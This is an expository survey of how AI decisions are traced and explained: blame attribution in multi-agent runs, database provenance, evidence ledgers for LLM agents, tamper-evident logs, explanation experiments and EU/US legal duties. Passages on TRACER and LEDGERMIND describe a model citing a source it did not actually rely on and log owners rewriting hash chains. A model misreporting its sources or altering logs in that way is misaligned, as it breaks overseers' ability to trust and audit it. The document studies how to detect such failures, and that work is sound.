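Chen and colleagues also define the responsible step differently, as the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent is supposed to check facts, the run can still succeed until the checker misses the error, so they blame the checker. Under the rule in Who&When, the agent that invented the fact would be responsible, because correcting that earlier step would also have saved the run.

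Correcting either agent would have led to success, so we can't choose between them by experimenting on the system. The choice depends on whose job it was to catch the error, so it is a judgement about responsibility as well as cause.

Under Chen and colleagues' formula, failure is inevitable once every feasible continuation of the run fails, and the formula doesn't refer to jobs. Taken literally, this condition might rarely be met before the run ends, since a language model could in principle detect almost any mistake at any time. The rule about checkers makes the definition workable by counting mainly the corrections that the system's design provides for.

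This suits designers who expect errors from a web-search agent and have added a checker to catch them, but it can also mislead them about what to improve. Suppose a researcher agent makes an error in 50 of 100 tasks, and the checker catches 45 of those errors. All five failures count against the checker and none against the researcher. Yet halving either the researcher's errors or the share that the checker misses would halve the expected number of failures. Moving the instruction "verify every fact" from one agent to another could also move the blame, even if both agents behaved as before.

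It also matters whether the checker was able to do its job. In the clinic, a checker that receives only the report "nothing abnormal" can't discover that the locator cut out the man's shoulder. Full logs help because they show what the checker received. In Tempe, the operator was the checker, and she could have seen the woman. But people who supervise an automated system for long periods tend to stop paying attention, and the NTSB also criticised Uber for not guarding against this.

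Other methods depend on similar judgments. When several corrections seem able to fix a failed run, EMFA assigns responsibility by fixed rules, for instance when choosing between the agent that made a plan and the one that carried it out. Part of its accuracy may therefore come from these rules matching the experts' conventions. Differences in these conventions also make it risky to compare scores from Who&When and TraceElephant directly.

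### Credit for a correct decision

These studies of language-model agents all attribute failures. Who&When includes only failed runs, and TraceElephant leaves out the 160 successful runs of the 380 Chen and colleagues collected.

The definition of a decisive error is hard to apply to successes in reverse, because a correct action has countless wrong alternatives, whereas the natural replacement for a mistake is the correct action. If a step counted as decisive whenever spoiling it would make the run fail, almost every step would be decisive, since a bad enough message at almost any step could ruin a run. An engineer could instead insert what a weaker model would have written, but the credit would then depend on which model she chose.

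Researchers who train teams of agents with rewards have long dealt with a similar problem, and their methods apply to successes as well as failures. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues published a method that calculates an agent's credit as the difference between the team's expected reward and the average expected reward if that agent had chosen other actions while its teammates kept theirs. Jianhong Wang and colleagues used Shapley values to assign credit in 2020. Both methods estimate credit to help train the agents, not to explain one decision to the person it affects.

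Computing a Shapley value for a language-model agent would require the success rate of every possible team. Magentic-One's five agents can form 32 teams, including the empty one, so running each team 20 times would take 640 runs per question. The engineer would also have to decide what replaces a missing agent, as she did for a missing film.

Suppose a team has a coordinator and two search agents, and succeeds whenever the coordinator and at least one search agent take part. The coordinator's Shapley value is ⅔, and each search agent's is ⅙. If the first search agent found the answer in a particular run and the second did nothing, they would still get equal credit, because these values are based on what each possible team could achieve rather than on what each agent did in that run.

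A correct decision can even depend on an error. The clinic's original system rightly flagged the woman's pneumonia, but only because the image model had learned to respond to City Hospital's name. Repairing only the image model could make the clinic miss her pneumonia. If the engineer also repaired the link that lost the laboratory value, the flag might return, this time for a good reason. If the engineer had examined only failed decisions, this case would not have led her to either fault, because the flag was correct.

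## Recording where a conclusion came from

If each part of the software had recorded what it received, the clinic's engineer could have found the lost laboratory value without repairing anything. The final component's entry would have been blank, and the entry for the link before it would have shown a result of 240 under an unknown code. Such entries make up a provenance record, which the software writes while it runs and which describes what happened. Ablation and patching are done afterwards and estimate what the system would have done with other inputs.

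How much the record can show depends on how the system combined its inputs. If it followed explicit rules, the record can show exactly which sources the conclusion requires. Researchers in AI and databases worked out how to do this long before language models.

### Storing the reasons for each belief

Doyle (1977), in *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving*, described programs that record a justification for each of their beliefs, the statements they currently accept. A program can use these justifications to find the assumptions behind any belief and to update its beliefs when someone withdraws an assumption. When two beliefs contradict each other, it can go straight to the assumptions responsible instead of undoing its latest steps one by one.

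In the fuller version of 1979, each belief is either "in" or "out", and a justification can require some beliefs to be in and others to be out. For example, the clinic's program could accept that the film belongs to the woman as long as "radiology has reported a mix-up" is out. If such a report arrives, the program withdraws that belief and everything that depends on it, but nothing else. Beliefs also can't justify each other in a circle. If the doctor writes "suspected pneumonia" because of the flag, and the next run raises the flag because of her note, neither the note nor the flag counts as justified unless something else supports one of them.

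Johan de Kleer's 1986 version stores, with each belief, every minimal set of assumptions from which it can be derived. Suppose the clinic replaces its final component with a rule that raises a flag if the film and the laboratory value together indicate pneumonia, or if the note alone does. The program would store two sets for the flag, {film, laboratory value} and {note}. If the film and the blood sample came from different patients, the program would mark the film and the laboratory value as contradictory and delete every set containing both, leaving only {note}. The engineer can read the sets to see what would happen if any one source were removed, though in the worst case the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of assumptions.

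Doyle (1983) called "reason maintenance" a less deceptive name for truth maintenance systems. They track what follows from the assumptions, not whether the assumptions are true.

### Where, why and how

Database researchers developed similar tools to explain query results. Peter Buneman, Sanjeev Khanna and Wang-Chiew Tan distinguished where-provenance from why-provenance in 2001, and Todd Green, Grigoris Karvounarakis and Val Tannen added how-provenance in 2007. The clinic's rule illustrates all three, with *x* for the X-ray, *l* for the laboratory value and *n* for the note.

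| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Where does the 240 on the screen come from? | The C-reactive protein field of the woman's laboratory report |
| Why is there a flag? | {*x*, *l*} is enough, and so is {*n*} |
| How did the rule produce the flag? | *x*·*l* + *n* |

In the formula, multiplication means the rule used two sources together, and addition means either route was enough. *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* (2025) gives the formula (*t*<sub>1</sub>·*t*<sub>5</sub>) + (*t*<sub>2</sub>·*t*<sub>6</sub>) + (*t*<sub>4</sub>·*t*<sub>5</sub>) for the query result "ModelA", where each *t* is a database row. Deleting row 5 would remove two of the three routes, but "ModelA" would remain because rows 2 and 6 together still produce it.

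To withdraw a source, the engineer sets its letter to zero. Without the X-ray, the clinic's formula becomes 0·*l* + *n* = *n*, so the flag stands on the note. But suppose the doctor wrote her note only because she had read the report on the X-ray. The engineer then has to replace *n* with *x*, which gives

*x*·*l* + *x*.

Setting *x* to zero now gives zero, and the flag disappears. Setting *l* to zero leaves *x*, so the flag doesn't need the laboratory value. The two grounds that looked separate both depend on the same film. The engineer can make this substitution only if the record shows where the note came from. A record that begins when the note arrives at the clinic's software would still give *x*·*l* + *n*.

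Simpler records lose some of this detail. Why-provenance drops the formula's coefficients and exponents, as *Query By Provenance* (2016) describes. If a stricter rule required two separate film readings and the laboratory value, and both readings came from the same film, the formula would be *x*²·*l*. Why-provenance would record only {*x*, *l*}, which doesn't show that the film was used twice. Lineage, as defined in *Automating the Analysis and Improvement of Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2026), merges the sources in the same way whether the rule needs them together or accepts either. The flag's lineage is {*x*, *l*, *n*}, a list of inputs that can't show that the note alone is enough.

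An engineer can also use the full formula to calculate other properties of a result. *Provenance Analysis for Logic and Games* (2019) lists the number of ways to reach the result, the lowest cost of reaching it, the confidence that it is true, and the security clearance needed to see it. To calculate each one, the engineer gives the sources suitable values and reinterprets the two operations. The values in this table are invented.

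| Question about the flag | "·" becomes | "+" becomes | Values of *x*, *l*, *n* | Result for *x*·*l* + *n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many routes lead to it? | Multiply | Add | 1, 1, 1 | 2 |
| What does the cheapest route cost? | Add | Take the lower | €40, €10, €30 | €30 |
| How much confidence does the best route deserve? | Multiply | Take the higher | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.72 |
| What clearance does a reader need? | Take the stricter | Take the looser | Confidential, public, secret | Confidential |

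Green and colleagues proved that one formula gives the right answer for every interpretation that obeys the usual laws of addition and multiplication, as *Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog* (2022) explains. An engineer can therefore store the formula and choose an interpretation later.

The method has mostly been limited to queries without "not". If the clinic's rule were "haze, and no old scar on record", the flag would depend partly on a missing record, and the basic formula has no letter for something that isn't there. (Doyle's "out" conditions do cover this case.)

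Calculating the formulas also takes time. Some systems rewrite each query so that it returns provenance along with the result, and others change the inner workings of the database. *Data Flow Control* (2026), which aims to enforce rules about how AI agents use data, found the overhead of capturing provenance prohibitive even for simple queries and policies.

### Entities, activities and agents

Most AI systems combine databases with programs, models and people, so a formula for a database query covers only part of the system. The World Wide Web Consortium published a more general standard, PROV, in 2013. It describes entities (such as files and values), activities (things that happen over a period of time) and agents (the people or software responsible). In the clinic's original system, the X-ray is an entity, scoring it is an activity and the image model is an agent. The record would show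 that the scoring *used* the X-ray and *generated* the score of 0.93, and that the final calculation *used* that score. Someone reviewing the flag could follow these links back to the X-ray.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to language-model agents. It adds entries for the agent, each tool the agent runs, each call to a language model, the prompt and the response. A small wrapper around the language model captures the prompt, the response and details such as the model's name and temperature, which controls how random the output is. All this goes into the same graph as the ordinary data, so an engineer can trace a sensor reading to a prompt and then to a decision.

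The example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer of metal, sensors record the state of the print, a physics model explores possible settings for the next layers, and a program scores them. An agent using GPT-4o then chooses a setting. Each choice is part of the information used for the next one, so an early error can spread through a print with thousands of layers. With the graph, an engineer could start at a faulty layer and work back to the decision where the error began. The evaluation is preliminary. It demonstrates queries but doesn't measure how often they find the right cause, and the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development.

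Souza and colleagues want to use the graph to answer questions such as which input data led an agent to a particular decision, but it shows only which data the prompt contained. Under PROV, software may not conclude that one entity derives from another just because an activity used the first and generated the second.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns this caution into nine relations in four families. The table applies one relation from each family to the clinic.

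| Relation | Example | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The final component received the note | Read the log |
| Derivation | The note paraphrases the radiologist's report | Check whether the content of one is a transformation of the other |
| Dependence | The flag would disappear without the film | Remove the film and run the system again |
| Support | The laboratory value makes pneumonia likely | Judge the contents |

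Wang and colleagues also propose marking each link with its origin. The software logs some links while it runs, and a person or another model infers others afterwards. The agent declares the rest, for instance by writing a citation. They consider these declared links the weakest. Without such marks, a graph that combines all three kinds of link would make a model's own claim about its sources look as reliable as a logged database query.

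### When a network combines the sources

A neural network's log records which sources the network received, but not which ones it used. The recording software can derive *x*·*l* + *n* from the clinic's rule. If a network replaces the rule, the software has no rule to read and can at best treat all inputs as jointly necessary, which gives *x*·*l*·*n*. This is cautious, because withdrawing any source then puts the flag under review. But it would also imply that the original flag depended on the doctor's note, which had no effect on it. And if the network would raise the flag from the note alone, *x*·*l*·*n* would hide that alternative.

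A log is much better at ruling sources out. The value in the laboratory report never reached the final component, so it cannot have raised the original flag. This reasoning holds only if the log is complete and the value had no other route to that component. If the doctor had also typed "CRP 240" into her note, the number could have entered as text. A log of a single run also doesn't cover what a model learned in training.

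A complete log also makes later experiments possible. To repeat the woman's case without the film, the engineer needs the exact prompt, the image as the model received it after any cropping or resizing, and the model's version and settings. The name of a commercial model may not be enough, because a provider can change the model behind the name. The experiment would then test a different system from the one that assessed the woman.

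Some systems include provenance labels in the model's input, hoping it will give more weight to some sources than others. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) tests for this influence by changing only the authority of a statement's source, while keeping the task, the statement, its position and the policy the same. For example, the clinic could attribute the words "suspected pneumonia" to the admitting doctor in one run and to an anonymous web page in the next. If the probability stays at 0.88, the test provides no evidence that the labels affect the model, though they may still help an auditor.

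### Evidence ledgers

An evidence ledger is a structured list of findings, each with its source, that an agent fills in as it works. Unlike an ordinary log, it can also limit the information available to the agent's later steps.

*Omni-Decision* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about video, sound, images and text. Before it uses any tool, the agent writes down what it needs to find out, which in one example is the identity of a brand, two dates and the number of months between them. Its ledger then has four lists: open needs, facts and calculations, confirmed evidence with its source and time, and unresolved contradictions. At each step, the planning model receives the original task, the ledger and the latest observation, which it sees only once. An earlier observation can therefore hardly affect the next step except through the ledger, which narrows the search for the evidence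 that influenced a step. As with late fusion, later steps lose any detail left out of the ledger, such as the side of the haze, unless the agent opens the film again.

*LEDGERMIND*, a 2026 system for answering questions about images, records the output of every tool as a standard entry in a Structured Evidence Ledger. These entries make up the state of the agent's work, and each later claim may cite only entries that are still active. A check then compares the names and numbers in the claim with the cited entry, to catch any that the entry doesn't contain. If a check fails, the system can repair the reasoning only through fixed types of change, none of which can add content that didn't come from a tool. The system also adjusts the amount of reasoning to the difficulty of the question. The paper reports more accurate answers and more faithful trajectories on several benchmarks and with several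 underlying models.

The restriction on repairs is valuable because a model that has to fix an unsupported sentence could easily invent a better-sounding source. But the checks don't verify the tools' outputs. If the clinic's image model wrote "opacity, right lower lung, 0.93" because of the hospital's name, a diagnosis citing that entry would pass. It would also pass if the language model had based the diagnosis on something else and cited the entry only to satisfy the rule.

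In *TRACER*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) train a model to write a provenance record with every sentence of its answer. The record names the tool call, the piece of evidence and one of three relations, namely quotation, compression (a faithful summary) or inference. A verifier checks that the call exists, that the evidence appears in its output and that the relation makes sense. During training, a single failed record reduces the reward for the whole answer to zero.

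To build the training data, Yu and colleagues gave a model existing runs of tool-using agents, with the correct answers, and had it write responses with records. They then removed each cited piece of evidence and evaluated the answer and the records again. If nothing changed, they discarded the record. This and other checks left 14,183 of 23,655 examples.

Removing the evidence comes closer to measuring influence than most citation checks do, but the test has two weaknesses. An example passes if either the answer or the provenance changes, and the provenance is almost certain to change once the cited evidence is gone. A change in provenance alone is therefore weak evidence that the answer depended on what was removed. Like leave-one-out, the test also discards good evidence when another observation contains the same fact.

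| Qwen3-VL-8B with tools | Correct answers | Tool calls on the test set | Valid provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 26.62% | 5,580 | – |
| Trained on examples of tool use | 70.94% | 4,949 | – |
| Trained on examples with provenance records | 73.56% | 4,034 | 77.53% |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning | 78.23% | 3,486 | 93.61% |

The paper's main result is a 23.80-point lead over the best commercial model with tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, that model had no training on this task, and most of the lead comes from ordinary training on tool use. The 2.6-point difference between the second and third rows is the fairest measure of what the records add. Reinforcement learning adds another 4.7 points, but the records may not be responsible for that gain, because the comparison doesn't include a model trained with reinforcement learning but without records. The drop in tool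 calls is less surprising, since the reward penalises every call that the answer doesn't validly cite, even if the call's result ruled out a wrong answer.

For a clinic, it also matters when the evidence was valid. *EviLedger* converts guidelines, drug labels and events from patients' records into permanent assertions with dated versions, so that someone can reconstruct the evidence behind a past decision. If a guideline changes in March, the woman's doctor should still be able to see what it recommended in February. In tests on 2,000 guideline changes and 1,200 contradictions between sources, the system detected both with an F1 of about 94%. The tests did not measure whether a model's decision followed from the evidence.

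### What a signature adds

The clinic's log begins when the film arrives, so it can't show whether someone altered the film beforehand. Signed content credentials extend the history back towards the source. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations. A camera or program attaches a statement of how it made or edited a file, along with a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. It then signs the statement with a secret key. Changing a single pixel changes the hash, so anyone can detect it. An editing program can add its own signed statement that refers to the earlier version.

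Suppose City Hospital's scanner signed its films this way. A valid signature would show that the holder of the scanner's key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. It wouldn't show that the film is of the right patient, because the signature would still be valid if a technician had typed in the wrong name before the scanner signed. It also wouldn't prevent the image model's shortcut, since the film really did come from City Hospital. A missing credential proves little, because many devices don't create credentials and many programs remove them.

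Hashes can protect the log as well. *Soei* (2026), which records the work of AI agents that write software, calculates the hash of each event *e*<sub>i</sub> from the event and the previous hash:

*h*<sub>i</sub> = SHA-256(*h*<sub>i−1</sub>, *e*<sub>i</sub>).

If someone changes an early event, for example from "rejected" to "accepted", its hash no longer matches, and neither do the hashes after it. The prototype checks about 126,000 events per second, so checking a log of a million events would take about eight seconds.

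A chain alone doesn't stop the owner of the log from changing an event and recalculating every later hash, or from deleting events from the end. To prevent this, someone else has to keep a copy of the latest hash. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format for signed records of an agent's messages, tool calls and reasoning. Operators could register these records with an outside service. A signature can't reveal events that the software never recorded or recorded wrongly. Wang and colleagues add that a perfectly protected trace can still contain a wrong judgment that a source supports a claim.

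Such protection was rare in the work they reviewed. None of the descriptions of provenance and monitoring systems established that outsiders could detect changes to the logs. Their collection of 71 works started from 15 chosen papers, so they may have missed some systems. The finding still matters for audits, because the person reading a log often has reason to doubt the organisation that kept it.

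### Gaps, privacy and storage

An incomplete log is most misleading when someone uses it to rule out a source. If the clinic logged only the final component, the engineer would see a blank where the laboratory value should be and might conclude that nobody had ordered the test. Agents can also leave a gap when they carry information between tasks in stored memory. A log that starts with the current task shows that the agent read a stored sentence, but not who wrote it, when, or from what source.

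Full logs are also a privacy risk. They can contain patients' records, passwords and confidential documents, and often keep them in more places than the original system does. *Soei* logs only hashes that identify the files, not their content. This also saves space, since a SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes and a chest X-ray usually takes up several megabytes. A hospital could delete an X-ray after some years and keep the chain of hashes intact, but an auditor could then no longer examine the image. Hashes of short values need extra protection. Anyone could calculate the hash of every plausible C-reactive protein level and find the one that matches, unless the software adds a secret random string to the value before hashing it.

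Wang and colleagues see a conflict between privacy and protection from tampering, because hiding part of a log may remove what a verifier needs to check. They suggest that committing only to the log's structure, meaning its entries, links and order, may be enough to detect deletions and rearrangements without exposing the contents. In the clinic's case, this would show that the final component received something from the laboratory's system, but an auditor would still need access to the contents to learn that it was a blank.

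### The logging duty in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring once the system is on the market, and help the organisations that use the system monitor its operation. Other parts of the Act and other laws cover giving reasons to the people affected.

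The duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to products under the safety laws listed in Annex I. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the original dates, which were in August 2026 and August 2027. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* sets out the legislators' reasons for the regulation's changes. The later date would apply to the clinic's software if it counts as a medical device that an outside body must assess.

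Article 12 is most specific about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Their logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. This links each match to the input that produced it, which is more than the article requires of other high-risk systems. But a log can meet the requirement by identifying the photograph that produced the match, without showing whether the system matched the face or the background.

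## Reporting evidence to the people who need it

An auditor can spend days on a log, but the woman's doctor has a few minutes, and the woman has never seen the software. Both need a report that presents the evidence behind the flag in a form they can use. It should let readers accept a sound decision, reject an unsound one, or contest one that someone else has made about them.

These tasks require different information. The doctor could accept the diagnosis based on the laboratory value alone, regardless of how the software used it. But to reject the software's grounds for the diagnosis, she would need to know that the image score depended on the hospital's name. To contest a decision, the woman needs to know which data about her the software used, so that she can correct any errors, and what would have led to a different result.

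A report that only makes readers trust an AI system more will lead them to accept more of its unsound decisions as well as more of its sound ones. Experiments therefore have to measure acceptance of sound and unsound decisions separately.

### Separate verdicts on used cars

Mishra and colleagues did this in an experiment with 240 people in Germany and Austria with some experience of buying or assessing used cars. Each participant saw 16 listings with photographs, technical specifications and an asking price, and decided whether the price was reasonable or too high. Three independent car experts had determined the correct answers beforehand. GPT-5.1 generated the advice.

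The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 60. One group saw only the overall advice. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications. The other two groups saw the same displays with written explanations.

The researchers picked the listings so that the overall advice was right in exactly 75% of cases both when the two verdicts agreed and when they disagreed. Agreement therefore gave participants no information about whether to follow the advice.

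| Change to the display | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Showing separate verdicts | 69.8% → 74.7% | 41.9% → 35.8% |
| Showing separate verdicts that agreed | 70.8% → 80.0% | 37.5% → 25.0% |
| Showing separate verdicts that disagreed | 68.8% → 69.4% | 46.2% → 46.7% |
| Adding written explanations | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |

Showing the separate verdicts made participants more willing to accept advice of either kind. The share of correct decisions rose by 2.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The experiment was only large enough to reliably detect gains of about 3.7 points or more, so a small benefit remains possible.

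Any such benefit would depend on how good the advice is. If the advice is right in a share *a* of cases, and the display has the same two effects as here, the gain in percentage points is

4.9*a* − 6.1(1 − *a*).

This is positive when the advice is right 75% of the time but negative when it is right less than about 55% of the time. The same display would then do more harm than good.

Following the advice every time would have given 75% correct decisions, and no group did that well. The best group, with separate verdicts and explanations, reached 66.9%. Participants rejected the advice in 30.5% of cases, and about two thirds of those rejections were mistakes. In these conditions, almost anything that discourages people from thinking for themselves will raise their accuracy, so accuracy alone is a poor test of an evidence report.

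Written explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.9 percentage points, a barely statistically significant increase. People rejected wrong advice slightly less often, but this difference could be due to chance. Mishra and colleagues found no sign that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

### Why agreement was persuasive

Participants responded to agreement between the separate verdicts but ignored disagreement. When both verdicts matched, the share who rejected wrong advice fell by a third. The researchers had expected the separate verdicts to help most when they disagreed, because the overall advice would otherwise hide the conflict.

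This may have been reasonable. Two assessments that agree are often more reliable than one, and the participants had no instructions or feedback telling them that this wasn't true here. The experiment shows that people use agreement as a cue, but it can't show how often the cue would mislead them in a system where agreement does predict accuracy.

The verdicts also don't show what the overall advice was based on. GPT-5.1 assessed the photographs in one call, the specifications in another, and everything together in a third, which didn't receive the results of the first two. The display therefore shows the model's verdict from each modality alone, which a buyer could easily mistake for an explanation of how it reached its overall advice.

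A disagreement between the calls does hint at which modality influenced the advice. The call with only the specifications is roughly the combined call with the photographs removed. If it returns "overpriced" and the combined call returns "reasonable", the photographs probably changed the answer, though the prompts also differed, so this isn't a clean ablation. If all three calls return the same answer, removing either modality changes nothing, and leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. Agreement persuaded participants, but the display shows least about what the advice used when the calls agree.

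Two matching verdicts are not as good as two independent opinions because, as Mishra and colleagues point out, both came from the same model and could share its errors. All the calls also received the asking price, so the model could have reached the same verdict twice from the price alone.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the results. The researchers didn't record whether participants looked at the separate verdicts. The verdicts based on photographs also tended towards "reasonable", which may have made disagreements seem uninformative. Only 16 of the 64 listings in the pool came with wrong advice.

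Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate verdicts only when they conflict, telling users what a conflict implies about reliability, and explaining the conflict itself instead of the reasons for each verdict. They have not tested these ideas. To tell users what a conflict implies, the clinic would have to find out how often its flags are wrong when the film and the laboratory value disagree, and report that figure next to the conflict.

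### Doctors and highlighted X-rays

Doctors might make better use of the evidence, since they know far more about X-rays than most people know about used cars. Mishra and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians accepted an AI system's findings about images more readily than its overall synthesis, because they preferred evidence they could weigh themselves. This preference doesn't show whether such evidence improves their decisions.

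Susanne Gaube and colleagues published a more direct test in 2023. They gave physicians X-rays with diagnostic advice and marked the relevant area on some of the films. The marks helped physicians, especially those who were not radiologists. But all the advice was correct, so the study could not show whether marks also make physicians more likely to accept incorrect advice.

In an experiment the same year, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested how a model's mistakes affect clinicians. They asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose the causes of patients' acute respiratory failure, which could include pneumonia. Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from an ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when the model also highlighted parts of the X-ray. Predictions from deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with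 highlighting, but the difference between these two losses could be due to chance.

This is discouraging for the clinic, whose image model also has a systematic bias. A doctor might notice a highlighted corner with the hospital's name, which is an unusually obvious warning, but many biases produce less obvious patterns. Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that doctors can't be relied on to recognise these from a highlighted image alone.

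### Whether readers open the sources

Citations let readers check the evidence, but only if they open them. The Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a Google results page contained an AI summary, people clicked a link in the summary in about 1% of visits. Most of these searches probably mattered little, though, and a doctor choosing a treatment has more reason to check than someone looking up a film.

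Citations can affect trust even when readers don't open them. In an experiment Yifan Ding and colleagues published in 2025, people trusted a chatbot's answers more when the answers had citations, even if the citations were chosen at random. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have exposed bad sources, but people who were already suspicious may also have been more likely to check.

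A third experiment, by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in 2025, had more favourable results. Its 308 participants relied more on a language model's answers, both correct and incorrect, when the answers came with explanations. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanations contradicted themselves.

It seems reasonable for a report to show evidence directly, so that readers don't have to click through to find it. The report could print the guideline's sentence about C-reactive protein, with its date, beside the laboratory value, and show the part of the film that an explanation mentions. The doctor would still have to judge this evidence herself.

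### What the law asks for

Most laws that require reasons were not written with these experiments in mind. These laws differ in who receives the information and whether it must concern provenance, influence or support.

| Rule | Reader | Provenance | Influence | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Person affected | Yes, for personal data | Yes | Not directly |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Organisation using the system | In part | In general, not for each case | In part, through accuracy and limitations |
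| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Person affected | In part | Yes, of the system on the decision | Unclear |
| US Regulation B | Rejected credit applicant | Not by itself | Yes | No |
| FDA, Criterion 4 | Health professional | Yes | In part | Yes |

The entries are a reading of the rules in this reference's terms. None of the rules uses these three categories.

### A ten-euro phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

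A company's written account of an automated decision can be as unfaithful as one produced by a language model. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The Viennese court that heard her case saw clear signs that the agency's information was wrong, since it implied that her credit standing was very good.

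The Court of Justice ruled that the customer has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles *actually applied* to her data, so an account that only sounds reasonable isn't enough. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, which rules out a complex formula or a description of every step. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), she must be able to understand which of her personal data the agency used and how, and it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

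That last suggestion measures influence. As with leave-one-out, testing one change at a time would miss two facts that are each enough for a rejection, such as a recent missed payment and a short time at an address.

The customer also needs a way to check the explanation. An expert appointed by the Viennese court recommended giving her the data used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers so that she could verify this information. A year of cases would expose most false formulas, many of which could fit a single case. Under the Court of Justice's ruling, the formula alone would not count as an explanation, though it could still help an expert check one.

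Such a list contains other people's data, and the formula may be a trade secret. The agency then has to give the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The court held that EU law does not allow Austria's rule, which generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret.

The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Since a 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, a score can itself count as such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. This rule probably doesn't cover a doctor who treats the flag as one clue among several, but it might cover one who always follows it.

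### The EU AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of an AI system's output. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it and of the decision's main elements. The organisation that used the system, rather than the company that built it, must provide the explanation.

To explain the system's role, a lender would have to find out whether the score determined the decision or an employee would have refused the loan anyway. This is a question about one subsystem's influence in a process that also includes the employee. The "main elements" are less clear, since they could mean the factors that changed the outcome or the reasons that justify it, and these may differ.

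Article 86 covers high-risk systems listed in Annex III, apart from those for critical infrastructure. Leaseurope notes in *New application dates high risk AI system rules* that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. A medical device generally falls under Annex I instead, so the woman at the clinic would usually have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

Article 13 applies at an earlier stage and requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output. Providers must also supply instructions that cover accuracy, limitations and known risks. In these instructions, the provider could warn the clinic that the image model performs badly on films from new hospitals. To find out what changed the score for one patient, the doctor would need a tool that the provider had built into the system.

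Article 13 applies from the same dates as the logging duty, December 2027 or August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The amended *Article 113* does not postpone Article 86, the right to an explanation, so that right appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. However, the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk are postponed until December 2027, and it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

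### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The official commentary requires the reasons to describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful.

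The commentary separates influence from support unusually clearly. If the age of an applicant's car lowered her score, the lender has to say so, even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The lender doesn't have to explain why the factor counted against her. If the clinic had to write such a notice about its original flag, it would have to list "name of hospital on film".

But the commentary lets lenders choose how to find the principal reasons in a scoring system. It mentions two methods, which compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average either among people who only just passed or among all applicants. In this invented example, the pass mark is 60 and the applicant has 55 points.

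| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 30 | 35 |
| Time at address | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Income | 30 | 20 | 30 |

Her largest shortfall is in payment history by the first method (10 points) and in time at address by the second (20 points). A notice with room for both factors would include both, but real scoring systems can have dozens of factors, and then the two methods may produce different lists. Both lists would be accurate about the score. Each list depends on the comparison used, as does the choice of a replacement for a missing film, so the notice would be more informative if it stated which comparison the lender had used.

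### Whether a doctor can review the basis

US law exempts decision software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. Criterion 4 requires the software to be intended to let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives its current interpretation in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance that it issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month.

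The clinic's software would fail the test however well it explained its results, because software that analyses a medical image is a device under Criterion 1. A program that received only the radiologist's written report, the laboratory value and the doctor's note could pass. A product that fails remains under the FDA's oversight but isn't banned.

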